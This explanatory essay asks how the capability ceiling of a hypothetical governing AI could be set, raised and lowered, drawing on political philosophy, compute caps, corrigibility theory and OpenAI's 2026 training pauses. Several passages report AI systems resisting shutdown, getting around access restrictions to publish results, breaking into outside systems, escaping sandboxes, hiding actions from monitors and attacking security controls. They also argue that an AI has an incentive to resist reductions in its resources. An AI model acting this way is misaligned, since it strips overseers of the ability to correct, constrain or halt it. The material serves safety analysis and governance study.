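# Raising and lowering the capability ceiling of a governing AI

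## What is a governing AI, and why would anyone cap its abilities and then move the cap?

A governing AI is an AI with binding authority to enforce a limited set of rules between communities. Nobody has built one, so accounts of how one would behave rest on argument and analogy. The idea comes from several writers on the long-term future who have looked for ways to let very different societies live side by side without attacking each other. Some would give a single AI the job of keeping the peace. Some also want to keep its abilities below a set level, called a capability ceiling, because an AI strong enough to stop every attacker could also do what the attackers wanted to do. But threats change, and a ceiling that is high enough in one decade may be too low in the next. Somebody therefore has to be able to move the ceiling, and the difficulty is making sure it rises when a danger requires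 it without creeping upward permanently.

### Many communities and one enforcer

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the setting its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Much of the book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud. Nozick then asks whether anyone could find such a state inspiring, and answers that its structure is what can be saved from the utopian tradition. He compares design devices, which build one society from a plan, with filter devices, which let people try many societies and drop the ones that fail. He also borrows the concept of the core from economics. An arrangement is in the core if no group could do better for itself by breaking away, and a community that people are free to leave must continually pass something like that test.

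The communities need not share the outlook of the state above them. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the example of one community with private property and another that lives as a commune or kibbutz. The state may impose only a few rules on all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later held that a society may coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights, or rights against interference. Someone must still enforce these rules. Thousand Nations' *The Framework Is Libertarian but Any Community Within It Need Not Be* (2009), a blog post on Nozick's scheme, lists some likely problems: communities impinge on each other and someone must settle the disputes, and a community may lie to its members about life outside.

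The blogger Scott Alexander worked out the enforcer's duties in more detail in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). In his thought experiment a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony usually has its own charter. Above them sits a united government, UniGov, which does the following:

- It keeps a military whose only job is to defeat any community that invades another.
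- It stops harms that cross borders, such as carbon emissions that threaten other communities.
- It keeps out broadcasts and goods that a community has chosen not to receive.
- It protects exit. Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get free passage elsewhere, and UniGov destroys a community that coerces people into staying.
- It enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities, since a child might otherwise never learn that leaving is possible.
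- It taxes people who take a community's benefits and then move away to avoid paying for them.

Alexander remarks that UniGov does very little, but its few tasks demand a great deal of ability. To stop every invasion, it must be stronger than the strongest community and any coalition likely to form. To protect people's ability to leave, it must detect quiet coercion inside communities it otherwise leaves alone. Giving UniGov only a few tasks doesn't limit how powerful it has to be, because that depends on the most dangerous community it faces.

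Both schemes also largely assume that the enforcer will behave well. A LessWrong post, *Why I Think Archipelago Is the Worst Post on Slate Star*, objects that Alexander's magician simply introduces a government that solves every problem. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas raised a related objection to Nozick, arguing that a state has a life and interests of its own and that even a minimal one would spoil the framework. Neither Nozick nor Alexander makes the enforcer an AI. Doing so is attractive partly because designers might, in principle, choose the AI's interests.

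### Goertzel's AI Nanny and Turchin's narrower version

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early proposal of this kind in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He expected technology to let ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and he doubted that human institutions could keep watch. He wanted to delay the Singularity, a runaway transformation of the world by self-improving AI, until people understood how to bring it about safely. To do this, he proposed an AI with access to worldwide surveillance, control of a huge number of robots, and general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", by which he meant perhaps the distance between humans and apes.

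He lists seven preprogrammed goals, and two of them bear directly on the ceiling. The AI would have a strong inhibition against "rapidly modifying its general intelligence", and within 200 years it would have to hand over control of the world to an AI more intelligent than itself. The remaining goals would have it:

- leave its preprogrammed goals unmodified;
- help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
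- prevent technologies that threaten its other goals;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
- stay open to suggestions that it has misread its instructions.

This is a much wider mandate than keeping the peace between communities.

The inhibition applies only to becoming more intelligent "rapidly", so it rules out a sudden jump in intelligence but allows slow growth, and it sets no level at which growth must stop. Later in the essay, Goertzel says more firmly that the AI could not make itself dramatically more intelligent during its term. In both versions, the limit is among the AI's own goals. He describes no outside body that could lower the AI's intelligence, or let it rise for one emergency and then bring it back down.

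The 200-year mandate is a term limit, but when it ends, control passes to something more powerful instead of returning to people. Goertzel calls the number somewhat arbitrary and suggests relaunching the AI for another couple of centuries if the hard problems are still unsolved. The abstract of his journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), also allows for an AI designed to delay the Singularity forever. In the 2011 essay, he answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

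In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin objects that Goertzel's AI is still superintelligent and therefore hard to control. He would instead restrict the kind of AI, using a narrow AI that draws its power from large amounts of data and other resources but lacks the general intelligence to take on every kind of problem. His "AI Police" would monitor every research centre able to build dangerous AI, doing what intelligence agencies do now but with no blind spots. The route he describes begins with one nuclear power using narrow AI to take over the world. He does not recommend this route, which he calls dangerous and possibly immoral. He says it would be much better for all countries to peacefully set up a committee on global risks, though even that committee would need the AI Police.

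### Rost's five conditions

Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, offers a more exact definition. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and he neither proposes an implementation nor claims that one would be feasible or desirable. He wants a concept precise enough to test against theories of legitimate government. An arrangement counts as "bounded superintelligent authority" only if it meets all five of these conditions:

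1. An artificial system holds a defined role within several levels of government, and its cognitive abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution across a broad range of relevant domains.
2. A constitution confines its authority to a stated domain, such as resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks or verifying compliance with treaties.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything that they have not explicitly delegated.
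4. The constitution gives human institutions override mechanisms with which they can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The arrangement must go through periodic reauthorization.

All the bounds in this list limit what the AI may do and for how long. None limits how capable it is, and the first condition requires it to be very capable. Rost notes that if the AI outperforms human institutions at every task, there will always be a reason to give it another, and he calls the resulting pressure to widen its mandate "structural and unrelenting". A capability ceiling would be a second safeguard if those limits failed. The override powers let people restrict the AI or remove it, but Rost sets out no procedure for temporarily giving it more ability and then taking that ability back.

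### Too low or too high

Turchin writes that a global government may be unable to foresee new risks if it doesn't adopt more advanced AI, but will face a new level of control problems if it does.

A ceiling can become too low without anyone lowering it. Suppose the communities set it at a level that lets the AI detect and stop any weapon that exists that year. If Goertzel is right that destruction keeps getting cheaper and requiring less skill, then within some years a small group will have a weapon the AI cannot detect or cannot stop. A community that relied on the AI and gave up its own defences would then be worse off than if it had never had the AI.

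A high ceiling avoids this by always keeping a large reserve of ability in the guardian, but everyone then lives at the guardian's mercy. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a person is unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used. By this standard, a ceiling can be too high even when the AI behaves perfectly.

Goertzel thinks the danger of misbehaviour is overstated. He argues that power's tendency to corrupt is a fact about human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic inclination to change them. This is a fair answer to the worry that the AI would become greedy, but a much weaker answer to the worry that its builders stated the goals badly. An AI that holds firmly to a mistaken goal can do harm without being corrupted, and the more able it is, the more harm it can do. Goertzel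 concedes that stating the goals precisely is a tough problem without a perfect solution.

If a permanently low ceiling and a permanently high one are both bad, an obvious alternative is to keep the ceiling low in ordinary times and raise it when necessary. A hypothetical case shows the parts this arrangement would have.

Forty communities share a governing AI. Its **mandate**, the only task for which anyone may use its power, is to stop attacks between them. Its **baseline ceiling**, the limit in ordinary times, is 100 units of computing power. When a hostile group starts to redesign its drones faster than the AI can track them, the communities vote for an **emergency raise** to 150 units for sixty days, using a quicker procedure than a permanent change would need. An **expiry clause**, also called a sunset clause, ends the extra power after sixty days unless the communities renew it. They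 might require an **escalating majority** for renewals, such as 24 votes for the first, 28 for the second and 32 for the third. They might also wire the spare processors to stay off until three separate bodies, called **keyholders**, have each turned a key.

Suppose the drones are gone by autumn, but the AI still runs on 150 units. Next year there is another scare, and the ceiling goes to 200 and stays there. This is a **ratchet**, a limit that moves easily one way and rarely moves back. Richard Kennaway gave an everyday example on the forum LessWrong, in David Althaus's thread *LINK* (2011) about Goertzel's essay. Britain's income tax dates from 1842, when it was introduced as a temporary measure. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

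**Corrigibility** is the AI's disposition to accept correction, restriction and shutdown by those entitled to impose them. Here it determines whether the AI lets the communities take back the extra 50 units. Rost notes that researchers do not yet know whether a system capable of resisting correction can have this property. **Bias** is the gap between the amount of intervention the AI prefers and the amount the communities would want if they knew what it knows. If the AI would search fifty workshops for drone parts and the fully informed communities would want thirty searched, the bias is twenty workshops. The communities are seldom fully informed, so when the AI reports that it needs more power, they have to judge the request partly on evidence the AI itself supplies.

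### What a cap leaves unsolved

In the same LessWrong thread, the commenter jimrandomh argued that a cap like Goertzel's adds little safety, because an AI with limited intelligence and full control over the world has most of the same problems as one with unlimited intelligence.

One of his reasons is that the AI's goals can drift even if it never modifies itself, because the world changes and so do the definitions the AI uses to interpret it. The other is that safeguards that sound simple can be very complex. For example, one rule forbids actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them. Whether people object depends heavily on how an action is presented, which the AI could control. It could also split an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces or act in ways too complex for anyone to follow. People might even come to trust it so much that they stopped objecting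 to anything. He also saw a security hole in the rule about staying open to suggestions, since an AI that accepts good corrections may accept bad ones.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI* page, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly think that a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully "Friendly" AI, one that reliably shares human values. None of this is based on experiments, but it is still persuasive against Goertzel's design, because that design gives the AI surveillance and robots from the start and restrains only the growth of its intelligence.

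The same commenter did think a time-limited ban on self-improvement was probably a good safeguard, provided it was short and served as a step in development and testing. Rost's analysis suggests another use for caps. He calls the gap in ability between an AI and its overseers "radical" once they can no longer independently evaluate its performance well enough to keep the usual checks working. Central banks know more than the legislatures that supervise them, but legislators with staff economists can still tell whether inflation is on target. A ceiling could aim to keep the gap from becoming radical, so that people can still catch the AI's mistakes.

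That has a drawback, which Rost describes in another context. An AI whose advantage comes from reasoning that humans cannot perform would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways they can follow. An emergency raise would temporarily give up some of this oversight to gain some of that advantage.

The objection is also strongest against a cap on intelligence alone. Another commenter in the thread, Oscar Cunningham, observed that an AI controlling so many robots and automated systems would need only mild intelligence to do a lot of good. The same must be true of harm. A ceiling on the number of robots, the reach of the surveillance or the actions the AI may take without permission would limit the damage from a badly stated goal, even without correcting the goal.

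## What would be capped, and can a raised ceiling be lowered again?

People can only cap an AI by limiting something they can count, and they can only lower the cap later if they can take some of it away. Intelligence doesn't come in units that people can count or take away, so designers would have to cap the things it runs on or acts through, such as computing power, the version of the model, the AI's freedom to change itself, the robots and money it controls, or the actions it may take without asking. Some of these are easy to switch off, but it is often much harder to undo what the AI did while it had them.

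### Five things to cap

Computing power already has a standard unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single step of arithmetic. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it, and he intends these figures to be adjustable. Together, the limits would keep AI from becoming too powerful and from working too fast. Governments would write them into law and chipmakers would build them into the hardware, which Aguirre considers feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. He wants to prevent smarter-than-human general AI altogether, so he does not advocate a governing AI, but the same limits could cap one.

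If the communities halve the operating limit, the AI does roughly half as much work from then on. If they halve the training limit, existing models are unaffected, because their developers have already done the computation. An AI could also use its operating computation to train its own successor, unless another rule stopped it. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, it would reach the full training allowance of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days.

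A ceiling on the model version restricts the AI to one approved model. Inspectors can check this exactly by comparing the model's file with the approved copy, and they can reverse an upgrade by reinstalling the old file if they have kept it. They cannot tell from the file how capable the model is. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that developers discover an AI system's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand. If another company maintains the model, that company may change it without notice, and then nobody can be sure that the version in use is the one they tested.

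*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-finding methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on the company's own software. It calls one danger of upgrading "model swap discontinuity". When the company installs a better model, its monitors still have the settings that suited the old one. An emergency raise that swapped in a stronger model would create the same mismatch at an especially bad time.

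A ceiling on self-modification restricts the changes an AI may make to itself or to the model that will replace it. Goertzel included such a rule in his AI's own goals. Overseers can instead impose one from outside, for example with a waiting period. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to help build later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Overseers can easily measure a waiting period, and they can undo a change if they saved an earlier copy. The size of a change is harder to judge, because a short edit can have more effect than many long ones.

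Physical resources include robots, factories, electricity, money and weapons. The communities can set a quota, check it with inventories and meters, and enforce a cut by recalling equipment or turning off the supply. But an inventory only covers what the inspectors know about, and it also has to include the means of making more equipment. An AI with 500 patrol robots and a factory that builds 50 a week will have more robots within three weeks than an AI that started with 600 and no factory.

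The remaining option leaves the AI's ability alone and restricts its permitted actions. Carlucci and colleagues require that an AI have only the permissions its current task needs, and that someone keep adjusting them while the task is under way. To compare one set of permissions with another, people need some kind of scale. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, suggest five levels of autonomy as part of a scheme for deciding who may use which AI:

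- 0: the AI answers when somebody asks it something, and does nothing else.
- 1: it can use a tool while preparing an answer, if a person approves.
- 2: it works through a longer plan, stopping at set points so that a person can check it.
- 3: people leave it to act in the outside world on their behalf for long stretches.
- 4: it can obtain more resources, start further agents or change how it is itself deployed.

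In the drone emergency, the forty communities might move their AI from level 2 to level 3 for sixty days. The levels are only ranked, so nobody can say whether the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the step from 3 to 4.

OpenAI has built a system, called Control Room, that lets people withdraw a model's permission to run. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that it gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which refuses if someone has stopped the job. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short while, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, every request fails until it is running again. This account rests on the company's own statements. If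 a governing AI's extra 50 units of computing power worked this way, they would stay on only while somebody kept allowing them, and the communities could lower the ceiling without the AI's help.

| What people cap | How they set it | How they measure it | How they lower it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Legal limit and locks in the chips | FLOP, or FLOP per second | Switch off processors | Trained models and finished calculations |
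| Model version | List of approved models | Compare files, then test what the model can do | Reinstall the older model | Copies elsewhere and the newer model's work |
| Self-modification | Ban or waiting period | Log of changes | Restore a saved copy | Successors the AI has helped to design |
| Physical resources | Quotas for robots, power or money | Inventories and meters | Recall equipment or cut the supply | Things the AI has built and hidden stock |
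| Permitted actions | List of allowed actions | Activity logs and autonomy levels | Revoke the permission | Effects of past actions, and accounts and programs the AI has created |

### Why a fixed limit does not stay fixed

If the communities cap computing power and never change the limit, the capability ceiling still rises, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a physical limit of *C* allows as much after *t* years as *C* × *g*ᵗ, called the effective compute, would have allowed at the start. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 27 in three years, so the communities would have to divide the limit by 27 to keep the ceiling where it was. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁵, and a governing AI's limit of 100 units would fall to fewer than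 four.

An emergency raise from 100 units to 150 increases the AI's computing power by half. If efficiency triples each year, the gains match that increase in about four and a half months and then exceed it, without a vote. Efficiency also improves by about 20% during a sixty-day emergency, so an AI that goes back to exactly 100 units can do what would have taken 120 when the emergency began.

This happens only if someone adopts the improvements. The estimates concern the training of new models, and a model that nobody retrains or replaces doesn't benefit from better training methods. It can still gain from better tools and software around it, but a ceiling on the model version would prevent much of the drift. The two ceilings therefore work better together. The drawback is that a frozen model faces attackers who are using the new methods.

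Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, which is close to the threefold figure. The estimated halving time ranged from five to fourteen months, equivalent to a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. Over three years, the low end multiplies effective compute by about 6 and the high end by almost 150. If the communities lowered their limit on the assumption of threefold annual progress, they might end up with an AI that had less than a quarter of the effective compute they intended, or more than five times as much.

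Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the improvement depends on scale, so large models have gained far more from new methods than small ones. A governing AI would presumably be large, so an average over models of all sizes could understate how fast its ceiling rises.

Because of the drift, Toh and Jain argue that training compute should set a floor and not a ceiling when officials classify a system. A system trained with a great deal of compute probably needs strict rules, but a small total doesn't show that a system is harmless. Existing law uses such totals in roughly this way. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a former American executive order required reports above 10²⁶. These thresholds trigger duties, whereas Aguirre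 would forbid anything above his.

Because of the drift, if the limit stays the same until the communities vote to lower it, those who want a stronger AI need only block the vote. If the limit instead falls on a published schedule, they have to act to stop it, although the estimates vary so much that any schedule would be a guess.

One could avoid these conversions by capping what the AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. An eight-hour ceiling would mean that the AI could complete a working day's task no more than half the time. But the measure is least reliable for the strongest models. In June 2026 METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not regard the figures as robust. If the ceiling were eight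 hours, the choice of figure could determine whether the AI was legal.

A more recent proposal faces the same difficulty. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This is close to a movable capability ceiling. It needs a scale that remains usable well above human level, where people have the most trouble writing the test and marking the answers.

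An AI might also influence the measurement. Carlucci and colleagues therefore require that evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data stay independent of the system under evaluation. They describe how a company could break this rule without noticing. The agent writes code, staff merge it, and the agent reads the merged code as background for its next task. After some months, the agent has written most of the tests and documentation that define normal behaviour, so they contain any systematic mistake it makes. A governing AI that drafted threat assessments could affect its overseers in the same way, since they would compare its new assessments with the ones it drafted the year before.

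Permitted actions also drift, though no one has estimated a yearly rate. In the scenario of Carlucci and colleagues, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more work but no more time. Each adjustment is reasonable by itself, but they all loosen control because people make them for the same reasons, to gain speed and reduce false alarms. The researchers inferred this from published documents, not from observation inside a company, so they have shown how it could happen but not that it does. They suggest that auditors track the number and age of the exceptions, which would at least give the communities a figure to watch.

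### What remains when the power is gone

Switching off fifty processors takes seconds, but it doesn't undo what the AI did with them. Suppose that during the drone emergency the AI worked out a plan for disabling any drone, wrote control software for several communities' power grids and trained a smaller system to watch the borders. After returning to 100 units, it would still have all three, and it could still read the drone plan even if it could no longer produce one like it.

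For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues require more than withdrawing a permission when an AI has exceeded its permissions and done damage. The operators must also find the unauthorised actions, revoke any credentials the AI obtained through them, remove the accounts and services it created, and restore the settings it changed. Even after a stop order halts the AI, programs it started may keep running, other automated systems may already have picked up its output, and a process may keep its old powers through a stored credential. This last kind of gap accounts for Control Room's 35 seconds. The scenarios were generated with help from a language model as candidates for engineers to check, and are not a record of accidents.

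Operators can find and delete credentials and accounts, but nobody can delete an idea once other people have it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small, harmless example. During an internal test, a model found a better way to train a small language model. Staff had told it to post the result only to an internal channel, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted the result to a public website as well. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't take back the method, because other people working on the same public challenge had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it. In a separate test, another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, found the method, used it and credited the source.

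A copied model is worse, because it can act. Toh and Jain write that a developer hosting its own model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards or retire the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer can do none of this to that copy. Others can modify it, share it, and remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars. If a governing AI trained a border-watching system during an emergency raise and sent it to forty communities, that part of the raise could not be reversed. The communities could prevent this by forbidding the AI to distribute trained models during a raise, or by running every such system on machines that the keyholders can switch off.

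Dependence can make the ceiling hard to lower even without any copying. Over sixty days of good protection, communities may send their own patrols home, let contracts for drone detectors lapse and connect their alarms to the AI. Lowering the ceiling would then leave them less safe than before the emergency, so they would have good reason to vote against it even if they never wanted a stronger AI. Carlucci and colleagues treat the technical side of this as a hazard in itself. They say a company must not deploy an AI in a way that creates technical or operational dependencies that prevent a safe return to an earlier state or an emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears anyway, the operators must restore their ability to shut the AI down before it continues with any action that affects safety. For a governing AI, this rule would require the communities to keep their patrols in working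 order throughout the raise and to rehearse the return to 100 units while the threat was still there, at some expense.

The requirements also apply after an AI has operated beyond what its safeguards could handle and caused losses. The operators must halt it, audit what it did and repair the harm. They may not restart it until they have validated the safeguards against the capability it actually demonstrated. After the drone emergency, safeguards that were adequate for a 100-unit AI may no longer be adequate for a 100-unit AI that has kept the plans it made with 150 units. In that case, the communities would have to erase what it learned, strengthen the safeguards or set the new ceiling lower than the old one.

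Carlucci and colleagues describe loss of control as the point where people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt what an AI does in time to prevent serious harm. The time limit matters especially for computing power. If an AI acts faster than its overseers can notice and intervene, the operators must slow it down or hold back its output until the overseers catch up. One reason to lower an operating limit is therefore that it makes other reversals possible.

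### Would the AI accept a reduction?

An AI that pursues almost any goal has a reason to keep its resources, even without greed or fear, because it would achieve less of that goal without them. Suppose the governing AI expects to stop 90% of attacks with 150 units of resources and 80% with 100. If stopping attacks is its only goal, it does better by resisting a cut from 150 to 100 units, as long as resisting lowers the share of attacks it stops by less than ten percentage points.

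Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in *Corrigibility* (2015), where they asked what goals would make an AI with a shutdown button behave well. The AI should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it by alarming or manipulating people. It should also make sure that any systems it builds behave the same way. One approach they examined adjusts the AI's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the reason to block the button, but leaves the AI with no reason to keep the button working or to give its successors one. None of the methods they considered met every requirement. When a ceiling is lowered, the AI also has to keep working properly with less capability.

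Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues were more hopeful in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, the AI is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is, and it can learn from the person's decision about the off switch. To apply this to a ceiling, suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that keeping the extra units would benefit the communities by 40 points and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 50. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4 if it keeps the units and zero if it gives them up. Letting the communities decide is best if they judge correctly, because they keep the good outcome and avoid the bad one, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 40 = 24.

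The result depends on how uncertain the AI is and how often people make mistakes. With the numbers above, deferring is better as long as the communities are wrong less than about 45% of the time. If the AI becomes 95% sure that keeping the units is good, deferring is better only if the communities are wrong less than about 6% of the time. A more capable AI will often be better informed and more certain, so raising the ceiling in an emergency could weaken the AI's reason to accept the end of the emergency. The argument for deferring also assumes that the AI wants what the communities want. If its builders gave it a mistaken goal and no doubt about that goal, the argument no longer holds.

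Experiments since 2025 offer indirect evidence for the worry. Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that some language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in some cases after explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. OpenAI found that its long-running model often kept looking for ways around a restriction where earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user. None of these systems was resisting a cut in its own abilities, but they behaved as if a restriction were an obstacle to finishing the task, as Soares and colleagues' argument predicts.

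Training seems able to change this, at least under test conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an experiment with tasks so hard that a model might try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests. The newer model Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after a real incident of the same kind and ran it on its own model, so the result is little evidence of how a model would behave in situations nobody has thought of yet. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that by late November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were telling the news site Axios that some unreleased models had become harder to control. A procedure for lowering a ceiling should therefore work even on an AI that would prefer to keep it high.

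### OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

No one has lowered the ceiling of a governing AI, but several times in 2026 OpenAI withdrew access to its most capable models or paused their training, and later reversed each step. The company has a general commitment to slow or stop systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and it presented the summer's training pause as an application of that commitment.

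In an early case, OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model after its unwanted behaviour. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. On that basis it restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention. This resembles the revalidation that Carlucci and colleagues ask for, except that OpenAI assessed its own safeguards.

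A larger pause followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. It then stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the models it planned to deploy next.

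On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Before going ahead, OpenAI required tests of the model's behaviour on a smaller scale, validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. It restarted the run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives a threshold that an outsider could check. Restoring the work also took extra computing power, since OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much as the work it monitored. If a governing AI needed the same share, monitoring its 50 extra units would take another ten.

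On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, because the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first such commitment by a leading AI company over cyber risks. When OpenAI prepared the release in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced hacking abilities. It told Fortune it would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration" and could help defenders with less potential for misuse. This put a ceiling on permitted users and actions without changing the model's underlying ability.

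The next pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a training run found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. An automatic alert went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. That was much faster than in July, when it had taken a week. OpenAI decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to different incidents, so accounts of the trigger vary.

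OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and the company fixed these before restarting, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. When training restarted, the company barred the models from the internet. A community could similarly give its AI back some computing power while keeping its permissions narrower than before.

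Outside checks were more limited. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes.

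In the published safety rules of the leading AI companies, Carlucci and colleagues found a named officer who could expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with a matching power to restrict it. They acknowledged that someone might hold that power without the public knowing. OpenAI's pauses show that someone in at least one company does, and can use it within days. But OpenAI itself decided when to lower the limits, what the conditions were and when it had met them, while the delays were costing it money.

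The pauses also did little to lower the capability OpenAI eventually reached. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn for more time to meet its safety criteria and, according to Exame, released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Five days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

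## How high should the ceiling be, and how far should it move when threats change?

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much freedom to give an expert who knows more than the person delegating but wants something slightly different. Applied to a governing AI, the simplest version sets the ceiling at the response the communities would want to the worst possible threat, minus the AI's bias. If the worst threat grows, the ceiling should rise by the same amount. This version leaves out the risk of losing control of a stronger AI, which largely determines whether raising the ceiling is worthwhile once it is included.

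### The best ceiling for a biased expert

The economist Bengt Holmström introduced the delegation problem in 1977. In this problem, a principal has authority but lacks information, and an agent has the information but different preferences. The principal can't pay the agent to behave well, so it can only restrict the agent's choices. This fits a governing AI fairly well, since it isn't obvious what payment would motivate one.

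In the earlier drone example, the AI's bias, *b*, was twenty workshop searches, or 0.2 if one unit of intervention is a hundred searches. Let θ (theta) be the severity of a threat, measured by the amount of intervention the communities would want if they knew everything. The AI knows θ and wants θ + *b*. The communities know only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *T*. Their loss is the square of the gap between θ and the AI's actual intervention, so an error of forty searches is four times as bad as an error of twenty.

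Now put a ceiling, *K*, on intervention. The AI does what it wants if that is below *K* and otherwise goes to *K*. A slightly higher ceiling changes nothing unless the present one is holding the AI back, which happens when θ is above *K* − *b*. If θ is between *K* − *b* and *K*, the AI is already searching more than the communities want, and extra room makes matters worse. If θ is above *K*, it is searching too little, and extra room helps. With equally likely severities and squared losses, the harm and the benefit balance when these two ranges have the same length. One has length *b* and the other *T* − *K*, so the best ceiling is

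*K* = *T* − *b*.

For *T* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8, or eighty searches. The AI makes as many searches as it prefers for threats up to 0.6, and eighty for anything worse. The formula holds until the bias reaches *T*/2. At that point the AI always searches up to the ceiling, so the communities might as well fix the number of searches themselves.

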